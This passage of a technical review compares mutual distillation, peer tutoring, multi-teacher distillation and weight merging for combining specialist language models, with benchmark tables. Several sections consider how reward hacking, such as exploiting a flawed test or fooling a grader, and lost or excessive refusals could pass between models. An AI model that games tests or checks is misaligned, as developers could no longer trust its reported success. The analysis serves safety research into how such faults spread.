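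With more than two branches, teaching between every pair becomes computationally demanding, so CoPD uses a hub-and-spoke layout. In the three-branch experiment, the text branch is the hub, which teaches and learns from an image branch and a video branch. Those two do not teach each other. Gu and colleagues chose text as the hub because the other two branches rely on the underlying language model for most of their reasoning. Image and video skills therefore combine only in the text branch and in the final merge.

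In the one-step calculation above, each policy had both a reward and a peer on the same prompt. A CoPD branch has a reward only on its own prompts and a peer only on the other branch's prompts, and this difference matters for safety. On a maths problem, the text branch follows only its reward, and the image branch copies the text branch.

If a developer applied this recipe unchanged to a competence specialist and a safety specialist, the safety specialist would copy whatever the competence specialist did on programming tasks, including its hacks, and the safety reward would never apply to those tasks. In the three-action example, if the copying were complete, both policies would exploit the flawed test 71% of the time, compared with 42% for the competence policy under mutual imitation on shared prompts. Any correction in CoPD would have to come from how training on one kind of prompt affects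 behaviour on another, or from the merge. This is an inference from the algorithm, since nobody has run the experiment.

### Behavioural overlap

Gu and colleagues teach during training because they think finished specialists have drifted too far apart to learn well from each other. They measure the drift by behavioural overlap. At each position in a text that the student writes, they take the $k$ likeliest next tokens under each policy and compute the share that appears in both lists:

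$$O_k(\pi_S,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(\pi_S)\cap\mathrm{Top}_k(\pi_T)|}{k}\right].$$

With $k=10$, an overlap of 0.8 means that on average eight of the student's ten likeliest tokens are also among the teacher's ten.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the measure in a study of one-way distillation. The study taught a 1.7-billion-parameter base model from two 4-billion-parameter teachers of broadly comparable ability. One teacher was a general chat model, and the other was a base model trained directly with RL. The RL teacher initially overlapped more with the student and produced a better student. The two overlap curves met later in training, but the gap in scores remained. In successful runs, overlap rose from 72% to 91%, and the shared tokens held 97–99% of the two policies' combined probability. Training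 on the shared tokens alone worked as well as training on the student's whole top-$k$ list.

In the first part of CoPD's pilot study, Gu and colleagues used one image specialist as the teacher and made a set of students by briefly training the base model at different sampling temperatures, which gave the students different overlaps with the teacher. They then gave each student the same amount of distillation. Students with more initial overlap gained more on WeMath, a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams ($r=0.89$). In the second part, the team trained a text specialist and an image specialist separately and compared each with the base model at intervals. Overlap fell steadily during RL, while a symmetric KL divergence rose tenfold.

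A teacher identical to the student has nothing to teach, so more overlap isn't always better. CoPD's alternating phases are meant to keep the branches from overlapping too little or too much. RL pushes them apart, so that each learns something the other lacks, and imitation brings them back together. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) later reported a similar pattern in one-way distillation, where the best students overlapped moderately with their teachers at the start and the overlap increased greatly during training.

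The pilot is suggestive, but it covers only one teacher and one benchmark. Changing the sampling temperature may also change other things about a student, such as how varied its answers are, so overlap may not have caused the gain. The second part shows that RL lowers overlap, but not whether overlap falls far enough to do much damage. Two later works give some reason to doubt that it does. *Train4Merge* (2026) found that teachers trained by RL move less from a shared starting model than teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning, and that students learn more easily from them. *MMVistaReason* (2026) used two finished RL specialists as teachers and reports that their predictions stayed relatively close to the student's. Distillation from them beat mixed RL at both model sizes. At 4 billion parameters, it scored 72.3 or 72.8, depending on the direction of the KL term, against 71.3 for mixed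 RL. Neither work tried mutual distillation, so it is unclear whether that would have done better.

### How much CoPD gained

Gu and colleagues tested CoPD on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. One branch trained on maths problems in text, and the other on reasoning problems with images. The scores below are averages over seven image benchmarks and five text benchmarks.

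| Model | Image | Text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.00 | 55.78 | 54.74 |
| Image specialist | 55.76 | 55.51 | 55.65 |
| Text specialist | 54.88 | 57.89 | 56.13 |
| Mixed RL on all the data | 55.69 | 55.48 | 55.60 |
| Image specialist teaches text specialist | 55.99 | 56.23 | 56.09 |
| Text specialist teaches image specialist | 56.44 | 56.09 | 56.29 |
| CoPD, text branch before merging | 56.26 | 58.61 | 57.24 |
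| CoPD, image branch before merging | 56.78 | 57.17 | 56.94 |
| CoPD, merged | 56.97 | 58.76 | 57.71 |

The merged model beat the better one-way run by 1.4 points and slightly outperformed each specialist in that specialist's own domain. Before merging, each branch already beat both one-way runs, so merging does not explain the whole advantage.

Gu and colleagues attribute the weaker one-way results to drift, but the scores support this in only one direction. When the text specialist taught the image specialist, the student's text score rose from 55.51 to 56.09, only about a quarter of the way to the teacher's 57.89. The image branch in CoPD got about 70% of the way. When the image specialist taught the text specialist, the student's image score reached 55.99, slightly above its teacher's, but its text score fell from 57.89 to 56.23, which looks more like forgetting than failed teaching.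 CoPD branches keep training on their own prompts while they imitate each other, and a one-way student that did the same might have kept more of its original skill.

In the ablations, the overall score was 57.04 when the image branch stopped teaching and 57.02 when the text branch stopped teaching. Teaching in one direction during training was about 0.7 points better than the best one-way distillation from a finished specialist, and adding the second direction gained about 0.7 more. It is unclear why removing the image branch's teaching, which covers only image problems, lowered the text score by 1.35 points and the image score by just 0.19. Branches trained on the same problems may stay closer together and merge better, or the result may be due to chance.

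Differences this small may well be due to chance. About three quarters of the merged model's lead over the text specialist on text came from one benchmark, HMMT 2025, a school mathematics tournament with 30 problems. The merged model scored 30.83 there and the text specialist 27.50, a difference equivalent to one problem. A specialist trained only on video questions also scored 30.83.

Using both RL and mutual distillation mattered more than the ratio between them. CoPD did best with 1.5 steps of RL for every step of mutual distillation, but it beat one-way distillation at every ratio Gu and colleagues tried. Overlap between the branches fell in each RL phase and recovered in each distillation phase, but stayed above 0.90 throughout.

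With a third branch for video, CoPD averaged 58.12 overall, compared with 56.99 for MOPD from three finished specialists and 56.79 for mixed RL. CoPD's lead was largest on text, where it scored 58.63 and MOPD scored 56.80. On video, mixed RL scored highest, with 59.62 to CoPD's 59.21.

A comparison with merging specialists that never taught each other is missing, and such merging could be a strong competitor. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), plain weight merging recovered 99.0% of the specialists' gains on an 8-billion-parameter model and 87.3% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared merging, mixed RL and MOPD using the same specialists and data. The three averages differed by at most 1.4 points at either model size, with merging first at 4 billion parameters and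 mixed RL first at 8 billion. CoPD's lead over its best rival is respectable, at about the size of that whole spread, but the ranking of its rivals seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

### Tutoring in words

In OPCoD, described in *Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), each model comments in plain language on the other's answers, then learns from its own reaction to the comments. Neither model has access to the other's probabilities.

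The method depends on a self-teacher, which is the same model with extra information in its prompt. For a question $x$, the model being taught (the tutee) writes several answers. The self-teacher sees the question together with $s$, one of the tutee's own correct answers if there is one, and $f$, the peer's feedback on the answer $y$ under review. The tutee learns to predict the same tokens without the extra information, by minimising

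$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,s,f,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a slowly updated copy of the tutee and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average. The peer affects the loss only through the change that its feedback makes to the tutee's own predictions. If the feedback changes nothing, the tutee learns nothing from it.

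Training runs in rounds. One model learns while a frozen copy of the other acts as tutor, and then they swap. In one example, a student stronger in physics got a heat-capacity problem wrong because it treated molecular vibration like translation and rotation. The tutor, which was stronger in chemistry, pointed out that the vibrational part should be separated from the measured total. With that comment, the student reached the right answer.

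Tutors sometimes give feedback unrelated to the question. When simply told to give feedback, one tutor responded to a question about a damped oscillator by discussing the density and stability of materials. Byeon and colleagues therefore require feedback anchoring, in which the tutor first quotes a technical term from the question and then writes a critique of three to five sentences without giving the answer. A filter discards the feedback if the term does not appear in the question, and removes phrases that reveal the answer. About 73% of feedback passed at the start of training and 75% at the end. The filter checks only that the feedback refers to the right question, so a relevant but wrong critique passes.

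A second safeguard decides whether a model may tutor at all. At the start of each round, both models take a validation test in domains $A$ and $B$. If $s_d^i$ is model $i$'s score in domain $d$ and $s_d^*$ is the better of the two scores, then model $i$'s total relative shortfall is

$$\Delta^i=\left(1-\frac{s_A^i}{s_A^*}\right)+\left(1-\frac{s_B^i}{s_B^*}\right).$$

A model may tutor only if its shortfall is at most 0.2. Otherwise it gives no feedback for that round, and the peer learns only from its own correct answers. Suppose one model scores 100 and 70 in the two domains, and the other scores 70 and 100. Each has a shortfall of $0+(1-70/100)=0.3$, so neither may tutor. Byeon and colleagues argue that 70 is a decent score, but each model can already produce better answers in its own strong domain.

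Among specialists, this rule stops the pairs with the most to teach each other from doing so. A competence specialist and a safety specialist differ sharply by design. If OPCoD used a test for each objective instead of the two domains, both specialists would probably fail the gate, and each would train alone.

### What tutoring gained, and what it broke

Byeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on chemistry, physics and materials science to make the students. They then trained each pair of students on the pair's two domains together, for 100 steps per student. The baselines were ordinary RL (GRPO) on the same data and self-distillation without a peer. Each cell gives accuracy in the pair's first domain, then in its second.

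| Pair | Student stronger in | Start | RL alone | Self-distillation alone | OPCoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials / physics | Materials | 65.1 / 48.1 | 67.8 / 53.8 | 62.2 / 52.3 | 70.5 / 55.3 |
| Materials / physics | Physics | 56.0 / 51.6 | 66.0 / 53.9 | 58.8 / 51.9 | 66.1 / 54.3 |
| Chemistry / materials | Chemistry | 56.3 / 56.1 | 62.0 / 65.6 | 70.9 / 65.8 | 71.3 / 69.8 |
| Chemistry / materials | Materials | 37.6 / 65.1 | 57.3 / 65.2 | 55.4 / 60.0 | 57.5 / 66.4 |
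| Physics / chemistry | Physics | 51.6 / 37.3 | 52.6 / 55.4 | 51.1 / 56.7 | 54.1 / 58.9 |
| Physics / chemistry | Chemistry | 48.6 / 56.3 | 54.3 / 62.8 | 56.4 / 69.9 | 58.8 / 70.2 |

Every OPCoD student improved in both domains, and OPCoD had the best score in all 12 comparisons. With self-distillation alone, three of the six students got worse in their original specialty. The materials specialist fell from 65.1 to 60.0 in materials when its training also included chemistry questions. But ordinary RL also improved every student in both domains, though one gain was only 0.1 points, so students could avoid that loss without a peer. In five of the 12 comparisons, OPCoD beat the better baseline by less than half a point.

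The tutoring also may not have been mutual in every pair. If the gate's formula is applied to the starting scores in the table, both students can tutor in the materials–physics pair, but in each of the other pairs one student has a shortfall of about 0.33 and would have given no feedback in the first round. This is approximate because the real gate uses a separate set of 60 validation questions. The chemistry student in the chemistry–materials pair would therefore have started without a tutor, yet it finished four points higher on materials than with self-distillation alone. Unless the gate let the materials student tutor in the second round, that gain came from something other than feedback.

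The break-rates are more directly relevant to whether peers pass on mistakes. Byeon and colleagues had each initial student answer questions, receive feedback from its peer and answer again. The break-rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong, was 2.77% with tutors that passed the gate and 6.53% with tutors that failed it. Some answers would change on a second attempt anyway, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

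Letting a weak tutor comment only in its stronger domain would still spoil more correct answers than using a tutor that passed the gate. In that domain, tutors that failed the gate spoiled 5.12% of correct answers, against 3.56% for those that passed. Correct answers to harder questions were spoiled more often. When a student had answered a question correctly only once in eight attempts, feedback spoiled the correct answer 21.88% of the time if the tutor had failed the gate and 13.79% if it had passed.

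A training comparison on the physics–chemistry pair supports the same conclusion. The physics student got worse at physics without feedback, and also when weak tutors could comment in their strong domain. It improved in both domains when tutors always gave feedback, and improved most with the gate. This suggests that a peer's feedback can help even if it is sometimes misleading, at least if correct answers are easy to recognise.

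### Faults in the peer

CoPD and OPCoD both reward correct answers to problems with known solutions, in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Byeon and colleagues measured refusals or harmful answers, or looked for reward hacking. Other work on mutual training has not filled this gap. *DrugReason* (2026) has a Llama model and a Qwen model teach each other through a symmetric KL loss, but to predict new uses for drugs. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* compared what peers should share and found that sharing successful outcomes best balanced stability and learning. It has no safety objective either.

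As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a safety-specialist language model and a competence-specialist one by distilling each into the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pair, an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks and an expert in helpfulness and safety, but the developers trained them separately and then distilled both into a third model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also distils safety in only one direction, from a teacher whose pretraining already included safety.

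The closest language-model experiment with two-way learning and a safety goal is WaltzRL, from *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It trains a conversation agent together with a feedback agent that comments on its answers. Unsafe responses fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that try to trick models into harmful answers, and over-refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench. But the two agents do not imitate each other, and they still work together after training, with the feedback agent stepping in when needed. The result therefore shows that joint training can reduce both faults, but not how either agent would behave alone after copying the other.

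The best available evidence on mutual distillation is indirect. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved at maths and distilled it from its own earlier checkpoint. The model lost almost exactly what it had gained from RL. They then repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. Although this teacher scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to the same low level. It moved toward the teacher's way of writing even though this made its answers worse.

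The overlap that helps skills transfer therefore probably helps faults transfer too, though this is an inference that no one has tested on hacking or over-refusal. CoPD's peer scores only tokens the student writes, so it cannot reward an exploit that a safety specialist never begins. Keeping the safety specialist close to a competence specialist throughout training makes it more likely to try the exploit occasionally, and a peer that favours the exploit would then give each attempt a positive score. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities as a kind of reward whose reliability needs checking on the student's own text, and a hacking peer would be a flawed reward in this sense.

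High overlap would not guarantee that two specialists handle safety the same way, either. The measure counts shared tokens and ignores their order. Suppose one policy opens its reply to a borderline request with "Sure" 98% of the time, and the other opens with "Sorry" 98% of the time. If the same ten tokens are the most likely openings for both, their overlap at that position is 1.0. Averaging over a long response would hide the difference further, because a few early tokens often determine whether a model refuses. Anyone who used CoPD with a safety branch would need to measure refusals and exploits directly.

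In OPCoD, a fault could spread between models only through words, and Byeon and colleagues warn that a malicious or compromised model could introduce misleading feedback that its peer then learns. A specialist that hacks its reward might also pass the gate, without any malice. The gate favors models with high validation scores, and the self-teacher learns from answers that the grader marked correct. If the grader can be fooled, a tutor that has learned to fool it looks competent, and a tutee learns from its own successful hack as if it were a correct answer.

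## Distilling finished specialists into one model

Developers of large models usually use MOPD, in which finished, frozen specialists teach a single student, and rarely let specialists teach each other. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers used it. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model for personal devices that learned from four teachers. All the evidence on MOPD concerns one-way distillation, but it includes direct measurements of how often specialists disagree, which research on mutual distillation lacks.

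### The algorithm

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain. They then copy the result once per domain and train each copy by RL, with whatever reward suits that domain. The copies do not interact, so separate teams can train them in parallel, and restarting one run does not affect the others. In the last stage, the trained copies become frozen teachers for a student that starts from the same fine-tuned model.

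At each step of the last stage, the student writes a response to every prompt in a mixed batch, and a domain label on the prompt determines which teacher scores it. That teacher reads the response and computes its own probabilities at each position. The student's parameters then move to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_S)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{d(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

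where $\pi_{d(x)}$ is the teacher for the domain of prompt $x$. Reading a finished text is much faster than writing one, and the teachers can read some responses while the student writes others. Ma and colleagues found that they added almost no time to training.

In this form the student gets no reward for correct answers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds one as a separately weighted term. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a 314-billion-parameter model with seven teachers, says that the developers switched grading off during distillation. Whether to include a reward matters when teachers have faults, because in the early experiments with damaged teachers, a true reward helped students recover much of the lost performance.

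### Sampled tokens and full distributions

The KL term is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the teacher has to send the student a lot of data at every position. Motif Technologies had software that could do this but chose not to use it. Its teachers supplied only the probability of the token the student had written, so each token's score was the same difference in log-probability as in CoPD. DeepSeek-V4's developers matched probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

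Both methods push the student the same way on average. Suppose the student opens its replies with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time, and the teacher uses each half the time. A sampled "Sure" scores $\ln(0.5/0.7)\approx-0.34$, and a sampled "Sorry" scores $\ln(0.5/0.3)\approx+0.51$. The average, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is $-0.08$, the negative of the reverse KL. Full-vocabulary training uses both numbers every time the student reaches that point, so its updates are less noisy.

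Matching the full vocabulary still does little to correct tokens that the student almost never writes, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability. If the student opened with "Sorry" once in 1,000 replies, the average push on that word's raw score would be about 26 times weaker than in the example, even though the student would be much further from the teacher. A student that had stopped refusing would probably be slow to relearn it this way.

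Ma and colleagues tried a compromise that compares probabilities for the teacher's 64 likeliest tokens. Restricting the KL sum to those tokens would let the student get a lower loss than a perfect match by moving probability to unlisted tokens. They prevented this by adding $\pi_{d(x)}(v)-\pi_S(v)$ for each listed token $v$. The extra information did not help. This version scored 0.909 and the sampled-token version scored 0.937, on a scale where 0 is the student's starting level and 1 is the specialists' level.

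That result depended on teachers that resembled the student. Ma and colleagues also replaced the maths specialist with a much larger and stronger model from outside the pipeline, which raised the initial KL from about 0.04 to 0.19 per token. With sampled tokens, the student's average maths score ended slightly below where it started. With the top 64 tokens, training collapsed and maths accuracy fell below 1%. This fits the argument behind CoPD that a student learns poorly from a teacher whose policy is far from its own, but suggests that specialists trained separately from one checkpoint can stay close enough to the student to teach it well.

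### MOPD against the alternatives

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with four other approaches on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, using specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering. The table gives the percentage by which each method closed the gap between the starting student and each specialist.

| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
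|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL on all domains | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| RL on one domain after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| Off-policy fine-tuning on teacher text | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Merging, plain average of weights | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Merging, task arithmetic | 73 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| MOPD | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

MOPD had the best average and the most even results. Sequential training went from instruction following to maths to software engineering, and maths got worse during the last stage. But MOPD's lead over mixed RL is small. About three fifths of it comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, where MOPD solved 50.4% and mixed RL 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks, each attempted once. In a similar comparison by Wu and colleagues, the ranking changed with model size, which is another reason not to make much of the order. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) found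 that MOPD matched or beat mixed RL on problems with images.

MOPD also reached the specialists' level in instruction following and software engineering within about 25,000 to 30,000 responses per domain, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. This comparison excludes the training of the specialists, each of which had already used at least 150,000 responses. MOPD still saves training for a developer who wants separate specialists anyway or expects to repeat the fusion often.

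The method also worked on a larger model, the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. The student beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, and its worst loss was 2.2 points, on instruction following. On the smaller model, Ma and colleagues also ran a second round, in which new maths and instruction-following specialists started from the distilled student and then taught it. The overall score rose from 0.937 to 0.986. Repeated rounds bring MOPD closer to mutual distillation because the specialists start with what the student learned from the others, although they never imitate the student during their own training.

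### Disagreement between teachers

MOPD lost much more in an experiment with a smaller model. Open-MOPD (Gao and colleagues, August 2026) first distilled each of three specialists into a separate 3-billion-parameter student. These students averaged 31.55 on their own domains. A single student that learned from all three specialists averaged 28.05, which was worse than mixed RL. Each skill could be learned from its teacher alone, so the loss must have come from combining them. The loss was 6.16 points for instruction following but only 1.89 for maths.

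An obvious suspect is contradictory teaching. To test for it, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score every token that the student wrote, and defined disagreement at a token as the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability,

$$c_t=\max_d \ln\pi_d(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\min_d\ln\pi_d(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A value of 1 means that one teacher gives the token about 2.7 times the probability that another does. The average was 0.126, and only 0.62% of tokens had a value above 1. That share was 0.31% on maths prompts and 3.9% on instruction-following prompts.

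When Gao and colleagues dropped from the loss the 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens on which the teachers disagreed most, the student's score fell by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points respectively. They also tried a consensus target, which replaced the assigned teacher with the average of all three wherever disagreement was at most 1, and the score fell by 0.83 points. Since this changed the target only for tokens on which the teachers roughly agreed, some of what makes a specialist good seems to lie in many small differences from the other specialists.

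Gao and colleagues blame their loss, which averages over all tokens in a batch and so gives long responses more weight. Maths and code responses averaged about 10,500 tokens, while instruction-following responses averaged 409. As a result, instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that the student learned from. Ma and colleagues' formula divides by the length of each response, which would avoid much of this problem.

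The remedy has three parts:

- It reweights tokens so that each domain contributes a third of the total. An instruction-following token gets a weight of about 33, and a maths or code token gets about 0.7.
- It then shifts weight toward whichever domain has the largest remaining gap between student and teacher. Shifting weight the opposite way made training collapse at step 74.
- When several updates reuse one batch of responses, it recalculates the student's probabilities before each update, because the student has changed since it wrote them.

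Together these raised the score from 28.05 to 31.24. However, the final runs also used larger batches with four updates each, and that change alone raised plain MOPD to 29.28. The remedy itself therefore added about two points.

Studies disagree on how much loss remains after such tuning. Gao and colleagues reported a score of 32.35 for their specialists, about a point above the student. A later study rescored the same released models and found the specialists almost five points ahead, at 35.68 against 30.93. Another study reran the distillation three times and got 32.6 for the student, against 32.5 for the specialists.

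### Interference in the shared parameters

The rescoring comes from Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, who locate the trouble in the student's weights. They start by approximating the MOPD loss for a student whose parameters $\theta$ are near those of the specialists, $\theta_d$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\frac12\sum_d p_d\,(\theta-\theta_d)^\top F_d\,(\theta-\theta_d).$$

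Here $p_d$ is the weight of domain $d$ in training. The Fisher matrix $F_d$ measures how strongly the model's outputs in that domain respond to a small change in each direction of parameter space. Moving away from specialist $d$ increases the expression only slightly in directions that barely affect its domain, and much more in directions that strongly affect it. The average of the specialists weighted by $p_dF_d$ minimizes this expression, and computing that average is a known method called Fisher merging. To this level of approximation, distilling the specialists and merging them have the same goal.

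Liu and colleagues built a merged model on this principle, which scored 32.52 without further training. They then tried to improve it by distilling from all three specialists at once, but this made it worse. With equal weight on each domain, its average fell to 30.91 within 50 steps, almost exactly the score of the released Open-MOPD student. The code score dropped even in a run where the reverse KL to the code teacher stayed below 0.001 per token. When they penalised the student for moving away from the merged model, code still fell from 24.09 to 21.18 in 20 steps, although the student's outputs stayed very close to the merged model's by the same kind of measure.

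Liu and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from updates to shared weights, not from a mismatch with the code teacher. Their best evidence is a simpler test in which they trained a copy of the merged model on instruction following alone, then added half of the resulting weight change to the merged model. The code score fell to 20.70. Other work describes similar interference. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) identifies incompatible updates to shared parameters as a central problem for MOPD, and *PMOPD* (2026) finds that each task's updates settle early into a few directions that have little similarity to those of other tasks.

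The KL argument is weaker, because a model's code score depends only on what it writes. If the score fell, its outputs on code prompts must have changed. A divergence of 0.001 per token is small, but over a 10,500-token response it adds up to 10.5. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* proves that the success rates of teacher and student can differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence summed over a whole response. When $K$ is 10.5, this bound is above 1 and so rules nothing out. To guarantee a difference of no more than three percentage points, $K$ would have to be below 0.002.

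The two diagnoses are compatible. Gao and colleagues found that teachers mostly agree about the same piece of text. Liu and colleagues measured how training on one kind of text affects the student on another kind, which depends on how the network's parameters connect the two. An update on a maths solution could disrupt the student's coding even if two teachers agreed on every token of that solution.

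The approximate loss also shows how the explanations combine, since the domain weight $p_d$ multiplies the Fisher matrix $F_d$. Suppose two specialists need different values of one shared parameter, 0 and 1, and their domains are equally sensitive to it. With equal weights, the student settles at 0.5. If the second domain has only 1% of the weight, as instruction following had in Gao and colleagues' first runs, the student settles at 0.01 and learns almost nothing from that specialist. If the specialists needed changes to separate parameters, the student could eventually satisfy both at any weighting, though it would learn the neglected domain slowly. Unequal weighting therefore does lasting harm mainly when specialists need different values of the same parameters.

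Balancing the domains probably cannot remove all of the interference, since Liu and colleagues saw performance losses even with equal weights. But they started from a merged model that was already good at code and instruction following, so it had more to lose in those areas than Gao and colleagues' student did. Several methods try to correct conflicting updates directly, but the optimiser can turn a corrected gradient back into a harmful step, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *UP-MOPD*.

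### When stored teacher text is enough

An approach that needs less compute is to have each specialist write its responses once, then fine-tune the student on them. It did poorly in Ma and colleagues' comparison, but the October 2026 study *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* suggests that careful tuning closes the gap. On four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the study compared fine-tuning on teacher text, matching the teachers' full probabilities on that text, MOPD, and a hybrid in which the student writes its own responses but follows a teacher's record of earlier steps. It tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

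On the 8-billion-parameter model, all four recovered between 96.9% and 99.3% of the specialists' gains. MOPD used 383 GPU-hours on one set of specialists and 416 on the other, while fine-tuning used 26 and 18. These figures exclude generating the teacher text, which is done once. MOPD preserved other abilities slightly better, by 1.1 points on average.

Fine-tuning's success depended on the learning rate and on filtering the teacher text. The best learning rates for the off-policy methods were about five times those for the on-policy ones, so using the same rate for both would put one group at a disadvantage. Keeping only the teacher's correct or successful responses improved fine-tuning's recovery by 6.5 to 7 percentage points and MOPD's by at most 1.6. In the rerun of Open-MOPD, fine-tuning on filtered text scored 32.1, close to the 32.6 for on-policy distillation. Gao and colleagues had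 reported 26.51 for a similar baseline.

In the main experiments, the student and its teachers all came from one checkpoint, so the student could match any one teacher almost exactly. The bound on success rates applies to KL measured on the teacher's text as well as the student's, so compounding errors cannot do much harm if the student matches the teacher closely enough on the teacher's text. The methods' results differed more when the teachers were larger than the student. A 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers recovered 99.3% of their gains on agentic tasks through fine-tuning and 73.3% through MOPD, but its scores on unrelated benchmarks fell by 14.8 points with fine-tuning and 3.3 with MOPD. Those benchmarks did not include safety, but such a student might also lose earlier behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests.

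Whether a student inherits its teacher's faults may depend more on filtering than on whether training is on-policy or off-policy. With stored text, developers can remove bad examples before the student learns from them. When Motif Technologies trained its software-engineering teacher on stored solutions, it kept only those that passed the tests, then discarded any that had copied the official fix from a public repository, which filtering by test results alone would have kept. MOPD has no equivalent step, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which reflect whatever habits the teacher has.

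### Teachers with different values

The teachers in these experiments differ in subject more than in values. The maths, code and instruction-following specialists all earn reward for doing what the prompt asks, never for declining. A safety specialist earns reward for refusing some requests that these specialists would earn reward for fulfilling. Gao and colleagues' finding that strong disagreement is rare is therefore weak evidence of how often a safety specialist would disagree with the others, or how much it would matter.

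Rare disagreements could also decide how a model responds, because the first few tokens often determine whether it refuses. If two policies disagree only on the first token of a 400-token reply, they disagree on 0.25% of the tokens, less than the 0.62% that Gao and colleagues measured. Refusals are also usually short, so a safety domain could lose its influence as instruction following did, by supplying a fair share of the prompts but almost none of the tokens.

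Published results rarely show whether the distilled model is safe. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026), which also distils maths, code and instruction-following teachers into one model, warns that its models may inherit harmful behaviour from their teachers and that better benchmark scores do not imply safety. A substantial share of the training for Motif 3's chat teacher was on unsafe requests, but the report's benchmark results for the final model include no test of harmful answers or over-refusal. The chat teacher also scored only the student's responses to chat prompts. Another teacher, trained with rewards for passing automatic checks, scored the student's work in a terminal. If that teacher had learned to cheat the checks and passed this on to the student, the chat teacher would not have scored the student's cheating.

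## Combining specialists by merging weights or by mixture-of-experts

Weight merging and mixture-of-experts both combine specialists through their parameters instead of by distillation. A merged model inherits whatever the weight arithmetic preserves, which can include a specialist's faults. A mixture-of-experts network keeps much of each specialist separate, which might seem to stop those faults from spreading.

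### Adding up the changes

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the base model and $\theta_k$ those of specialist $k$. The difference $\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_0$, known as a task vector, records everything that the specialist's training changed. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\tau_k,$$

where the weight $\lambda_k$ sets how much of each change to keep. With $\lambda_k=1/K$, this is the plain average of the specialists. Suppose a competence specialist and a safety specialist share a base model and differ from it in three parameters.

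| Parameter | Base | Competence | Safety | Merged, $\lambda=0.5$ each | Merged, $\lambda=1$ each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The specialists move A in opposite directions, so the merged model keeps the base value and loses the benefit of both changes. Only the competence specialist changes B, and averaging halves that change. Adding both specialists' changes at full weight preserves the change to B but overshoots on C, where both made the same change. Two popular methods try to reduce such conflicts. TIES discards the smallest changes and, where the remaining changes differ in sign, keeps only those with the dominant sign. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

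Merging can lose little performance when there are few specialists. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites the 2023 work that introduced this kind of merging, where merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' performance and a merge of eight kept 91.2%. A single model trained on all eight tasks kept 99.4%.

A shared starting model helps because merging makes sense only if each parameter plays a similar role in every specialist. Two networks that start from different random parameters may compute the same feature in different places, so averaging their parameters mixes unrelated parts. Copies of one base model start out identical, but they can still move too far apart. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) explains that when two models' internal representations disagree, their average falls in a region that neither model occupied.

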